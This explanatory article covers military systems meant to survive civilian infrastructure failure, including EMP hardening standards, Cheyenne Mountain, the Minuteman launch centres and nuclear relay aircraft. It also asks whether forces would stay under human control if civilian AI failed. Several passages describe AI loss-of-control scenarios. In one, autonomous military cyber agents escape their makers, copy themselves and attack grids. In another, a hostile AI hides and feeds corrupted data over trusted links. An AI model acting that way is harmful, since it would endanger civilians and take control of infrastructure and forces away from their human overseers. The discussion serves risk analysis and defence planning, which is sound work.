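# Military systems built to survive the loss of civilian infrastructure, and whether they would keep forces under human control if civilian AI failed

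## What these systems are and the argument they bear on

Armed forces rely on civilian infrastructure for much of what they need. They draw electricity from commercial utilities, send data over privately owned cables, and move freight on ordinary railways. They also keep some systems for use if that infrastructure fails, including underground command posts, aircraft that relay orders to nuclear forces, fuel stocks, government-owned ships and ammunition plants, and computer networks with no link to the internet. Planners designed the oldest of these systems for nuclear war.

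Artificial intelligence raises a newer version of the same problem. Companies are using AI systems to run more of the power, networks and supply, and those systems can also fail. The question is what armed forces could still do if that happened, and on whose orders. A unit might have fuel but no one with the authority to command it, or the president might be unable to reach it. Most of the public evidence is American.

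### Terms for the systems

A hardened system can keep working through a specified physical or electronic attack. For example, a welded steel shield hardens a radio room against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, but not necessarily against anything else. A self-sufficient system can do its task for a specified time without civilian power, communications or deliveries, as a base can if it has its own generators and wells and a month of diesel. A system's endurance is how long it can do its task on the supplies it holds, and it is limited by whichever necessity runs out first. A command post with ninety days of food and ten days of clean water has an endurance of ten days.

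A military system can have either hardening or self-sufficiency without the other. A shielded bunker with two days of fuel is hardened, but it loses power on the third day of a blackout. The United States has had a similar gap on a national scale. Stockton and Paczkowski (2019), in *Strengthening Mission Assurance Against Emerging Threats*, pointed out that the Defense Department had worked for decades to protect its key communications against electromagnetic pulse, yet until recently had given electric utilities little help in protecting the grid that feeds its bases. Conversely, a base with a large fuel depot may keep running through a month-long blackout but still lose its unshielded electronics to a pulse. A protected enclave is a system that is both hardened and self-sufficient, together with its crew and stocks.

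Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the current American target for self-sufficiency at 90 days in a memo of 30 September 2026 that launched a programme called FORTRESS. Major bases in the continental United States must become able to maintain power, water, fuel and communications for that long without outside help, as Cook reported in *What is FORTRESS?* (2026). The target does not show how long bases could last now. A senior defence official has conceded that parts of the plan could take years, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of its goals "extremely ambitious".

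Military writers call a capability organic when the force owns and runs it rather than contracting for it. A navy tanker with a navy crew is organic, unlike one hired from a shipping company. An air gap is the absence of any connection between a network and outside networks, so someone has to carry files in, for example on a disc. NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) is the people, sensors, links and procedures by which leaders direct nuclear forces. It includes the radar that detects a missile launch, the line that carries the warning to the president and the crew waiting in a launch centre.

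### Control of forces and control of AI

Human control over armed forces consists of being able to order them to act, being able to withhold action, and knowing enough to choose between the two. A general whose radios are dead cannot order forces to act. If missiles would launch automatically on a computer's warning, their commanders cannot withhold action. A president who can send any order and stop any launch, but cannot tell whether a reported attack is real, does not have meaningful control.

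This is a military version of a more general account. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) defined control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a working loop, in which someone or something senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and repeats these steps until the goal is met. Knowing enough corresponds to sensing, and ordering corresponds to intervening. Withholding has no single counterpart in their scheme, but it is probably closest to their requirement that the parts of a system pursue goals in line with those of the whole, which a missile battery violates when it fires without orders.

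Two of their other points also apply here. Control exists at different levels, so a government may lose touch with a brigade and still direct the war. Humans can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, as when a blackout leaves generals at a headquarters unable to communicate with their forces.

"Loss of control" usually means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a number of definitions and found that a main difference is whether control can be regained. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes AI systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose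 AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible.

Stix and colleagues then rated twelve scenarios from the literature by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt, and divided the range into three degrees. Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A definition with the wording "extremely costly or impossible" covers the bounded and strict degrees but not deviation. The bounded degree matters most for military questions. Strict loss of control leaves nobody to give orders, but in a bounded event, an armed force that still answers to humans is one of the few things that might help contain the damage.

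A country could lose control of AI in civilian life and still control its armed forces, at least for a time. Rogue software might operate in the payments system while every regiment still obeyed its officers. A country could also lose control of forces without losing control of AI, since an ice storm can cut off a command post. Whether losing control of civilian AI would also cause a loss of military control is an empirical question.

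### The claim that civilian failure comes first

One argument says that it would. On this view humans would lose control of AI in the civilian economy and infrastructure before they lost it in the military, and military control would fall as a result. Its steps are these:

1. AI spreads sooner, and with less oversight, through the civilian economy than through the armed forces.
2. Armed forces depend on civilian power, networks and transport.
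3. So when humans lose the civilian systems, they lose control of the armed forces too.

No author seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from writers with quite different worries, and numbering the parts makes them seem to fit together better than they do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humanity might lose its influence without any sudden takeover, gives the fullest account of the spread of AI through the economy. It starts with competition, arguing that a firm that keeps strict human supervision over its AI systems will be at a disadvantage against a rival that lets them decide, and may eventually go out of business. AI labour is also easy to expand, because a company can copy a system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The law adds to the pressure to automate, because employers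 of people face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, while AI systems carry few equivalent burdens. Finally, once firms expect a task to be automated, they stop investing in people who can do it, which makes the automation harder to avoid.

All of this supports "less oversight" but does little to support "sooner". Kulveit and colleagues describe a regulatory gap between AI and human workers, and do not compare companies with armies. They expect rivalry between countries to give states strong incentives for "early and aggressive" adoption, and cite military applications as one reason. Stix and colleagues likewise list both critical infrastructure and the military as high-stakes places to deploy AI, and expect economic and strategic incentives to push AI into such places. The claim that civilian life goes first therefore needs separate evidence.

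Dependence on civilian infrastructure is far better documented. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026) reports that American bases rely "almost exclusively" on the civilian grid. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says that powering domestic installations costs close to $5 billion a year and that almost none of the power comes from sources the Defense Department owns and controls. No federal statute or state utility code requires a utility to reconnect a base before an ordinary household. Federal law requires bases to have power for their critical missions 99.9 per cent of the time by the end of 2030. But Santos, who drew on 26 interviews with people in defence, energy and government, found that staff often leave backup equipment unchecked and that many missions have no working backup generation.

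The US military relies on civilian infrastructure for transport and communications as well as electricity. In *America's Military Plans Depend on Infrastructure It Doesn't Secure* (The Cipher Brief, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, and Mike Minihan, a retired general, trace what happens when the army sends a tank to Europe. The tank leaves its base on a commercial railway and passes through a civilian port, and the people moving it coordinate over privately owned networks. Montgomery and Minihan write that military planners have spent decades assuming all this would be available on the day of mobilisation.

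Emergency generators can power a base for only a limited time. Stockton and Paczkowski warned that in a blackout of more than a week, generators start to break down and fresh fuel becomes hard to get. Many of the people who run a base live off base, in towns whose water, sewage and hospitals would also be failing. A growing number of planned microgrids, the small local grids that let a base cut itself off from the main one, would burn natural gas, but the pipelines that deliver it increasingly need electricity from the main grid to run their compressors.

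There has been one inadvertent test. In July 2016, after a failed coup, the Turkish government cut off commercial power for nearly a week to Incirlik, an air base from which the United States was flying missions against Islamic State. The US Air Force ran the base on standby generators but had to fly fewer sorties, and Stockton and Paczkowski cite a study which found that a longer cut would have stopped the flying altogether. The episode is good evidence that forces depend on civilian infrastructure, but much weaker evidence for the argument's conclusion, because commanders ordered the reduction themselves and nothing in the account suggests that they lost control of their aircraft. Similarly, a tank stuck in a rail yard is delayed but still under its crew's control. Writers on base power and military transport are mostly concerned with foreign attackers, bad weather and delay, and ask whether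 forces can fight on time rather than who commands them.

The remaining step, from civilian failure to the loss of military control, has little published support. The closest is another passage in Kulveit and colleagues, who use "misalignment" for the condition of any system, including an economy or a state, that stops producing what humans want. They argue that misalignment in one such system should not be expected to stay there. The channels they describe are ones like lobbying, tax revenue and cultural pressure. For example, companies that grow rich on AI use their money to shape policy, and the state follows the economy away from what people want. These channels are different from a physical failure such as a blackout at a command post.

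The argument about armies is that people would lose control of the military because a state chose to automate it, which could happen even while civilian infrastructure kept working. Every government so far has needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would weaken that check.

Civilian and military systems might also fail together because of a shared fault, without either failure causing the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If an electric utility and an army logistics office both relied on the same AI model, a single flaw in the model could disable both at once. To an outside observer, this would look much like a civilian failure that led to a military one, but protecting the civilian system would not have saved the military system.

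In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider AI systems that armed forces might build to plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. They argue that states would probably aim such weapons at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of civilian suffering is a strong means of coercion. Smaller powers might also want one to retaliate automatically if an enemy killed or cut off their leaders. Fear of falling behind would tempt governments to field the weapons before testing them properly. If one escaped its makers and spread copies of itself, the military failure would come first and bring down the civilian grid. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. Still, their reasoned forecast runs against the first premise,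 because the least supervised and most dangerous AI system in a country could turn out to be a military one.

Dubber and Lazar also observe that an autonomous vehicle or aircraft that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and without them it can do only limited damage before it stops. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. Dependence on supply lines makes a human-led force vulnerable, but it would also limit a rogue machine, provided that people still decide what gets delivered.

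### Three kinds of civilian AI failure

"Failure" can mean very different events, and a full fuel tank is a better answer to some than to others.

In a sudden outage, the AI systems that run a grid, a port or a telephone network stop or malfunction unintentionally. Stix and colleagues expect that such malfunctions might still occur even if researchers learned how to give AI systems the right goals. For a base, the result resembles a severe storm, and the base must last on its stocks until repair crews finish. A base with 90 days of supplies would outlast a three-week blackout but not a six-month one. Most American planning for base power deals with outages of this kind, whatever their cause.

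An attack by a hostile AI system is worse than an outage of the same size because the system can adapt. It can wait, hide, and strike again after repairs. Dubber and Lazar stress that if it had copies on many machines in many countries, defenders could not be certain they had removed the last one. Stockpiles and thick walls help less against such an attack, since false information can arrive over a link that the crew trusts. Montgomery and Minihan imagine Chinese hackers corrupting cargo manifests and sending fuel deliveries to the wrong place, and an AI system could do the same. The ability to make informed decisions would probably suffer before the ability to give orders. Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep AI weapons of this kind from spreading and to develop defences, some of them using AI, that can detect and disable them. For the infrastructure itself, they also recommend precautions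 such as manual overrides, non-digital backups of critical records and manual signalling.

People could slowly become dependent on AI in a way they can no longer reverse, without any attack and perhaps without any breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues describe the general form of this scenario, in which each handover of work to AI makes sense by itself, but people gradually lose the skills they would need to take the work back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which small disruptions accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a critical event brings on the catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of these scenarios, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A major war or a long blackout would interrupt that progress.

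If slow dependence does happen, the systems that armed forces keep for emergencies are badly suited to it. Their crews train to seal themselves in when outside supplies stop. In slow dependence, supplies keep arriving while fewer people remain who could route a train or issue spare parts without the software. Endurance counted in days of fuel does not measure that loss. In The Cipher Brief, Montgomery and Minihan ask for national exercises that assume failed communications and corrupted logistics data. They want them as practice against China, but the same exercises would also show whether anybody still knows how to move a division without the software.

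## Cheyenne Mountain and the missile launch centres

Cheyenne Mountain is a military command post inside a granite mountain in Colorado. The missile launch centres are small underground rooms on the Great Plains from which Air Force officers would fire the Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile. Both have their own generators and heavy physical protection, and they are about as close as any American system comes to being protected enclaves. Their generators, stocks and standing crews would also help in a blackout unrelated to nuclear war.

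One hazard that such sites must withstand is the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electric and magnetic fields that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends to the ground. The armed forces have a detailed published standard for protection against it, which shows what "hardened" means and how to check that a site is still hardened.

### How the pulse arises

A nuclear weapon that explodes more than about 30 kilometres up sends gamma rays through air too thin to stop them. The rays heading downward reach denser air, where they knock electrons out of molecules. The electrons fly off at close to the speed of light, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which makes them radiate. Because the electrons start at almost the same moment, their radiation adds up to one sharp pulse, called E1. It peaks within nanoseconds and is over in about a microsecond.

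Military and international standards assume a worst-case E1 field of 50,000 volts per metre, according to *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), a guide from the Department of Homeland Security's National Coordinating Center for Communications. Much of the damage comes through wires, which act as antennas. An overhead power line can pick up about 300,000 volts, and unshielded wiring inside a building about 20,000. Manufacturers typically test commercial electronics against fast surges of only 500 to 1,000 volts. Ordinary lightning protectors help only partly, because E1 rises about a hundred times faster than a lightning surge and some of it gets past before they react.

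The second part, E2, lasts from microseconds to about a second and also comes from radiation striking the atmosphere. It resembles the pulse from a nearby lightning bolt, so ordinary surge protection handles it fairly well. The main worry about E2 is that E1 may already have destroyed the surge protectors.

E3 comes from the fireball, a mass of hot, electrically charged gas. As the fireball expands and rises, it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field for seconds to minutes, much as a solar storm does. The National Coordinating Center recommends planning for a field on the ground of 85 volts per kilometre in the continental United States, about 600,000 times weaker than E1's 50,000 volts per metre. A two-kilometre power line would collect only 170 volts from this field, but a 200-kilometre line would collect 17,000, enough to drive a nearly steady current of hundreds or thousands of amperes through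 equipment designed for alternating current. According to the WBDG, a reference site for designers of US government buildings, this current can overheat a transformer's core and windings until the transformer is useless.

An attacker cannot maximise both the strength of E1 and the area it reaches. E1 is strongest from a burst at about 75 kilometres and weakens considerably above 100, according to CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a 2025 paper by two US Army officers. A higher burst reaches more ground because its horizon is farther away, roughly 2,200 kilometres for a burst at 400 kilometres compared with 1,000 for one at 75. The damage would also be uneven. One device might fail while an identical one a few metres away survived because it lay at a different angle.

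### The tests of 1962

Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962, so direct evidence of the effects comes from a few tests on equipment of that period. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, about 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms went off and a telephone company's microwave link failed, but most of the island's power stayed on.

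It is easy to read too much into this result, in either direction. Honolulu was far from the burst and received a field well below the worst case. The electronics of 1962 had far larger and tougher components than a modern microchip, and the power system contained far fewer of them.

The Soviet Union tested over land, exploding a 300-kiloton weapon about 290 kilometres above Kazakhstan on 22 October 1962. According to accounts Soviet scientists gave in the 1990s, the pulse blew fuses and set off surge protectors along a 570-kilometre overhead telephone line. It also shut down a power cable about 1,000 kilometres long, even though the cable was armoured with metal and buried nearly a metre deep. Soil considerably weakens the fast part of the pulse, but the slow part reaches well below the depth of a cable trench. The accounts came decades after the test and give little engineering detail,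 but they are better evidence than the effects in Hawaii for what would happen to a continental grid.

### The dispute over the blackout

Congress set up a commission on electromagnetic pulse (the EMP Commission) in 2001. In 2008 the commission warned that a single attack could shut down a large part of the grid, and that many people might eventually die for lack of the basics of city life. By 2017 it described a threat to the survival of most of the population.

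The commission predicted that recovery would take months or years because it expected many things to fail together. E1 would damage control electronics at thousands of places at once, and E3 would then destroy large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Repair crews would need telephones, fuel and water, all of which depend on electricity.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, reached a milder conclusion in 2019 after a three-year study. Its engineers fired simulated pulses at the digital relays that protect power lines, then modelled the national grid. They estimated that E1 at 25,000 volts per metre might damage or disrupt a relay at about one line terminal in twenty, and that a stronger field would affect more. They expected a blackout across several states, but damage to only a small number of large transformers. Recovery would take about as long as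 after other large blackouts if utilities had already protected their equipment against E1. Summaries often leave out that condition, which most utilities have not met.

The disagreement is partly over the size of the slow pulse. The institute assumed an E3 field less than half as strong as the commission's 85 volts per kilometre, which the commission's engineers derived from the Soviet measurements. The institute also concentrated on the high-voltage transmission system and did not model in comparable detail what would happen to power stations, local distribution or the telephone networks that engineers would use to restart everything.

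Later work has moved both positions a little. William Radasky, an engineer who co-wrote the commission's report on E3, noted in *A Cost-Effective Plan to Harden Existing Facilities*, published in In Compliance Magazine, that the international standards body for electrical equipment was doubling its worst-case E3 figure, which favours the commission. But he also wrote that the strongest E1 field typically covers less than a tenth of the exposed area, and that fields near the edge are two to ten times weaker. E3 may fall to a tenth of its peak or less at the edge, and may be more than ten times weaker where the rock deep underground conducts well. Only a few of America's 9,000 or so high-voltage substations would therefore experience the worst case. Radasky still considered E3 a serious threat to large transformers, which would take years to replace if many failed together.

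Neither camp is neutral, since utilities would have to pay for much of the protection and Radasky's company works on pulse protection. He and George Baker, who led the Pentagon programme that wrote the military standards, both advised the commission and wrote the Homeland Security guidelines, so those guidelines are not independent support for the commission's view. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2019), in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0*, an Air University report that takes the threat very seriously, accepted that there is little consensus on how far the damage would extend. A regional blackout of several weeks seems a reasonable planning case after a single burst, though it could last much longer if many transformers burn out.

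A nuclear pulse also differs from some failures of civilian AI in that it damages transformers. If a faulty AI system shut down a grid without damaging the transformers, engineers might restart the grid within days of regaining the controls. If an AI system deliberately overloaded equipment, they could have to find replacements, which is the problem the commission described.

### What the military standard requires

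The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), a standard numbered MIL-STD-188-125-1, covers fixed sites that handle urgent command, communications and intelligence work. It applies where even a momentary disruption could ruin a mission such as warning of an attack or ordering retaliation.

The basic idea is to put the equipment in a closed metal box. The shield must be continuous across walls, ceiling and floor, with every seam sealed, and builders usually weld it from steel a few millimetres thick. Equipment inside needs no special hardening, so a commander can install ordinary commercial computers and replace them when they wear out. These computers rely entirely on the shield for protection.

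Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and each 20 decibels cuts the field by a factor of ten. If a field E₀ arrives outside a shield of S decibels, the field inside is:

E = E₀ × 10^(−S/20)

Shielding of 80 decibels cuts an electric field to one ten-thousandth of its strength, so 50,000 volts per metre outside becomes 5 inside. The rest of this comparison is based on the National Coordinating Center's rules of thumb for ordinary buildings.

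| Building | Shielding (decibels) | Field left from 50,000 volts per metre |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wood | 0 | 50,000 |
| Masonry | 5 | about 28,000 |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 | about 16,000 |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 | 5,000 |
| All metal, no windows | 30 | about 1,600 |
| Shield with 80 decibels | 80 | 5 |

The field inside a metal-sided building would thus be a thousand times stronger than the field inside the military shield. The military shield's margin is large enough to allow for some uncertainty about the threat. Some Russian authorities have described special weapons producing 200,000 volts per metre, which 80 decibels of shielding would reduce to 20 volts per metre. But such weapons would also cause a larger surge on incoming cables, which a thicker wall would not reduce.

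The 80-decibel requirement applies from 10 megahertz to one gigahertz. Below that range, the minimum falls to 60 decibels at one megahertz, 40 at 100 kilohertz and 20 at 10 kilohertz. Since E1 carries much of its energy between about 1 and 100 megahertz, the figure of 5 volts per metre is slightly too low for its lower-frequency components. E3 lies far below 10 kilohertz and enters along long power lines. Sites can defend against it by blocking the current on those lines or by disconnecting from them and running on generators. The Department of Defense therefore requires each site to have hardened generators that can support the whole mission without commercial power.

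Every hole in the box has to be protected against the waves. Air and water usually pass through metal tubes too narrow for the waves to travel along. A wave passes freely only if its frequency is above a cutoff, which for a square tube is roughly the speed of light divided by twice the tube's width. A tube 10 centimetres wide has a cutoff of 1.5 gigahertz, safely above the range that the shield has to block. Waves below the cutoff die away inside the tube if it is long enough, which as a rule means at least five times its width.

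The entrance for people works on the same principle. A metal corridor 2.44 metres wide has a cutoff of about 61 megahertz, so it weakens waves below that frequency, and its doors need to meet the full requirement only at higher frequencies. The corridor has two doors so that one can stay shut while somebody goes through the other.

Cables are harder to protect, because a wire that carries a signal will also carry a surge. Each wire passes through a surge arrester, which diverts most of the current, and a filter, which removes much of what remains. Optical fibre conducts no electricity and can enter through a narrow metal tube. Radio antennas have to stay outside to work, so they need their own protection.

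To test the shield, inspectors divide it into squares about three metres wide and place a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. They measure each square at 380 or more frequencies with the antennas in two positions, taking at least 760 readings per square. A shield fails if the readings at three consecutive frequencies fall below the required curve, or if more than a tenth of the readings in any tenfold band of frequencies do. Inspectors also inject large pulses into the cables and measure what gets through.

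After construction, engineers test the site a second time while it performs real or simulated missions. They must show that the remaining currents do not interrupt the work. If something fails, the authority operating the site decides whether the failure would have stopped the mission. This is sensible, since outsiders may not know which interruptions matter, but it also lets the organisation that depends on the site judge its own results.

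Meeting the standard can add fairly little to the cost of a new building. Architects of a utility control centre in Houston estimated in 2013 that an 80-decibel shield would add about 4 per cent, as Radasky reported in In Compliance Magazine. Utilities have built three such centres in the United States using the military standard with some changes. In an old building, raising the shielding from 20 decibels to 50 by patching leaks is difficult and expensive.

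The 1998 text is no longer current. GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021), a catalogue entry, lists version MIL-STD-188-125-1A as active from 31 March 2021. Its distribution is controlled, and outsiders need federal approval to obtain it. Scott and Rooney (2018), in *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards*, described recent changes to the standard, including a new appendix on small shielded enclosures, revised test methods and changes to a few pass marks. The new version's published scope still requires periodic retesting, but the public cannot check whether all the older numerical limits remain.

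According to Baker, in *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*, the standard also covers only the local ends of communication links, on the assumption that others will provide long-distance links that survive. Two command posts could each pass every test and still be unable to communicate with each other if the links between them failed.

### How protection decays

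A leak in an electromagnetic shield is easy to miss, because in normal use the computers inside work equally well with or without the shield. The Department of Defense therefore requires a built-in monitor for large changes in the shield, a retest of the affected area whenever somebody cuts a new hole, and a general retest at least every seven years. Seven years is a long gap between general tests, because people keep adding cables, and doors, seals and metal joints all wear or corrode.

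Some components can fail unnoticed. Many antenna surge protectors contain a small gas-filled tube that conducts only when the voltage gets too high. When the tube wears out, it may stop conducting, and the radio then works normally but has no protection. The National Coordinating Center for Communications advises replacing the tubes every few years, since testing them is dangerous and they cost only a few dollars.

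Management decisions can also undo protection. A common defence against E3 is a transformer with one ungrounded winding, which stops the slow current from passing from the public grid into the building's grounding. The WBDG warns that private companies taking over the electrical systems on bases tend to install transformers with grounded windings on both sides, because these carry more load for less money. This makes the base more vulnerable, and the engineer who orders the transformers may not know about E3.

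Buildings sometimes provide much less shielding than planners would assume. Radasky reported tests of concrete substation buildings in which the shielding was as low as 6 decibels, which only halves the field. These civilian buildings were not designed to the military standard, but they show why an estimate based on construction materials is a poor substitute for a measurement. Little comparable data on military shields is public, partly because officials may classify the test results.

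There is more evidence of neglect in the missile force, though it concerns blast protection and procedures rather than shielding. In 2013 the Air Force disciplined launch officers for leaving a blast door open while a crewmate slept. Reviews that Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered the following year found ageing blast doors that would not seal and three missile bases sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads. The Air Force probably did not maintain its shielding perfectly either, since shielding is less visible than blast doors. Santos's finding that staff at many bases leave backup power equipment unchecked supports this inference.

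### Cheyenne Mountain

The Cheyenne Mountain complex became fully operational in April 1966 as the combat operations centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. *Beyond the Blast Doors*, an official Air Force feature by Roughton from 2016, describes 15 buildings under 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of granite. They rest on more than 1,300 springs and stand 18 inches clear of the rock, so they can move when the mountain shakes.

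Two steel blast doors, each weighing 23 to 25 tons depending on the account, close off the complex from its entrance tunnel. Guards can close them by hand, without electricity or hydraulics. This takes 40 seconds, compared with up to 20 seconds using hydraulic power, according to Lee's *Blast Doors*, an Air Force photographer's caption.

The complex normally takes electricity from the city utility in Colorado Springs. Its backup is six diesel generators of 1,750 kilowatts each, according to *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, a history page from the C&E Museum, a Canadian military museum. The complex also has banks of batteries. The volunteer-edited Military Wiki puts the diesel store at 500,000 US gallons. If that is right, the fuel would last about four weeks with all six generators at full output, and longer at the lower load the complex probably needs.

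Water is unlikely to be the first supply to run out. Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* reports that springs inside the mountain produce more than the base uses. It also lists a reservoir of 1.5 million gallons for water supply and 4.5 million gallons for absorbing heat from the machinery. Filters can remove chemical, biological and radioactive particles from incoming air.

Roughton gives no official figure for how many days the complex could hold out, and food is the obvious omission from the public figures. Chavana reports in the Air Force article *Airmen operate America's fortress* that more than 500 service members and civilians work behind the doors. Feeding 500 people for a month is quite possible, but a commander could make supplies last longer by sending most of them home before closing the doors. How long the complex could hold out depends on how many people the mission needs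 and how much food is stored.

A fire could make the complex uninhabitable before its food ran out. Matthew Backeberg, a firefighter there, told Roughton that his crew would have to handle any fire largely by themselves, with engineers steering the smoke while the crew guided people to safety. People sealed inside the mountain because of danger outside could not evacuate as they would from an ordinary building.

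Steven Rose, the complex's deputy director, told Roughton that it is the "number one rated EMP protected facility" and that the surrounding granite is a natural shield. The granite probably protects it less than the steel buildings inside do. Earth and rock weaken the fast pulse, but dry material does so much less than moist soil, and granite is a poor conductor. A press-tour report by infonews.ca described the buildings as made of steel plates, and the military standard calls for a closed steel box. A surge can still enter along a power or data cable unless the entry point has an arrester and a filter.

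Rose also cited no test results for his claim. The original designers did allow for the pulse, as he said, but they finished long before the Pentagon began writing its protection standards in the early 1980s. Later upgrades may well have brought the complex up to those standards. NORAD's commanders have at least acted as if they trust it. In 2015 Admiral William Gortney, then NORAD's commander, said the command was moving communications equipment back into the mountain because of its protection against electromagnetic pulse.

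The people inside Cheyenne Mountain mostly combine reports from satellites and ground sensors around the world and pass the result to commanders, who advise the president. Rose compared the complex to a brain stem, where the nerves come together. If the long-distance links failed, the crew could have power, air and water for weeks and still not know whether missiles were on the way.

In 2008 NORAD moved its main command centre to Peterson Air Force Base, a conventional site nearby, and the mountain became the alternate. If a crisis threatened the main centre, the commander would move into the mountain with advisers. This would be easy with a day's warning. After a sudden electromagnetic pulse or a fast-moving failure of civilian networks, the alternate staff might be protected inside the mountain while their commander was still trying to reach them.

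### The missile launch centres

The launch centres are smaller than Cheyenne Mountain and have a much more direct role in using weapons. The Air Force keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos around bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, and 45 launch centres control them. Two officers staff each centre, normally for 24 hours at a time. They work tens of feet underground, in a room that hangs on shock absorbers inside a shell of steel and reinforced concrete.

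Each centre has primary responsibility for ten missiles. Five centres form a squadron, and any of them can monitor and command all 50 of the squadron's missiles, so a crew can take over if a neighbouring centre fails. Buried copper cables connect the centres to each other and to the silos. The Air Force keeps many of these cables under air pressure, so technicians can detect a leak or a cut from a drop in pressure. Burial protects the cables from weather, many accidents and much of the fast pulse. It offers less protection against E3, as the Soviet power cable showed, so the equipment at each end has to withstand any current that reaches it.

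In peacetime, local utilities supply the electricity. If they fail, diesel generators start, and batteries keep essential equipment running if the generators stop too. A civilian blackout would not disable the missile force on the first day. Over weeks, though, the generators would need fuel and mechanics, and relief crews would have to drive long distances on public roads, so even a centre that survived an electromagnetic pulse might run short of rested crew.

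The two-person crew guards against a single officer launching missiles through malice or error. An emergency action message is a short coded order to nuclear forces. When one arrives, both officers check it against authentication codes that they keep under lock. The message must also supply the code that unlocks the missiles, because the crew does not have it beforehand. To launch, the officers turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach all at once.

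Even then, one crew normally cannot launch immediately. The missiles respond at once when two centres in the squadron send the command. If only one sends it, a timer starts, and another centre can cancel the launch before the timer runs out. Several other crews could therefore stop two rebellious officers, who would still need the unlocking code.

This arrangement is strong on two parts of human control, ordering action and withholding it, but much weaker on the third, knowing enough to choose. Launch officers can establish that an order is authentic, but they do not see the evidence for the attack that prompted it and have no authority to weigh that evidence. They therefore protect against a forged order or an unauthorised launch much better than against a mistaken president. If corrupted warning data deceived the president into giving a genuine order, the crews would launch the missiles,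 and they would be following the procedure correctly.

Crews can also lose control without a civilian failure or an attack. In October 2010 the launch centres of one squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 missiles for most of an hour, leaving the underground crews unable to monitor a ninth of the country's silos. Investigators traced the trouble to a faulty circuit card in a launch-centre computer, inside the enclave. The fault did not enable the missiles to launch themselves, and officials said that the president could still have used them, since aircraft can send launch commands by radio when the centres cannot.

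Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman, covers the silos, cables and launch centres as well as the missile. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the earlier estimate, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. Much of the increase came from construction. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos, but in 2025 it concluded that it would mostly have to dig new ones. Early in 2026 it expected to finish the restructuring by the end of the year and to have the first missiles in service in the early 2030s.

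The design would replace the old copper with optical fibre, which cannot pick up a surge, and reduce the number of launch centres from 45 to 24. Fewer centres would be easier to maintain and staff, but losing one would matter more. Until the replacement is ready, the Air Force has to keep the old equipment working. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that the Air Force might need to operate Minuteman III until 2050, when the oldest launch centres would be nearly ninety years old.

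## The aircraft that relay nuclear orders

Missile launch centres can receive orders over buried cables, but submarines on patrol stay submerged for weeks to avoid detection and have no cable connection. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed nuclear warheads on submarines, so a president who could not reach them would lose the use of most of the deployed arsenal. The armed forces maintain several radio routes to the submarines, including one designed for the worst conditions that uses an aircraft trailing about eight kilometres of wire.

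The Air Force and the Navy each fly a type of aircraft that relays orders to nuclear forces. The Air Force's four E-4Bs are Boeing 747s converted into flying command posts for the president and other national leaders. The Navy's 16 E-6Bs are a version of the Boeing 707 airliner. The Navy calls its relay mission TACAMO, short for "Take Charge and Move Out", and has flown it since the 1960s, at first with converted C-130 cargo planes.

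### From the president to the submarine

Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, command can pass to the E-4B and E-6B aircraft if the telephone network and the military's landlines have failed and neither the Pentagon's command centre nor its counterpart in Nebraska is answering.

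The president first has to reach the E-4B, either by boarding it or by calling it over a satellite or radio link. The Air Force always keeps one E-4B ready to take off within minutes, and varies the airfield where it waits so that an enemy cannot plan on destroying it there. An officer confirms the president's identity using codes that the president carries. With the landlines gone, this first contact may be the step most likely to fail, because a president away from both the aircraft and a working command post would depend on whatever radios the accompanying military staff had with them.

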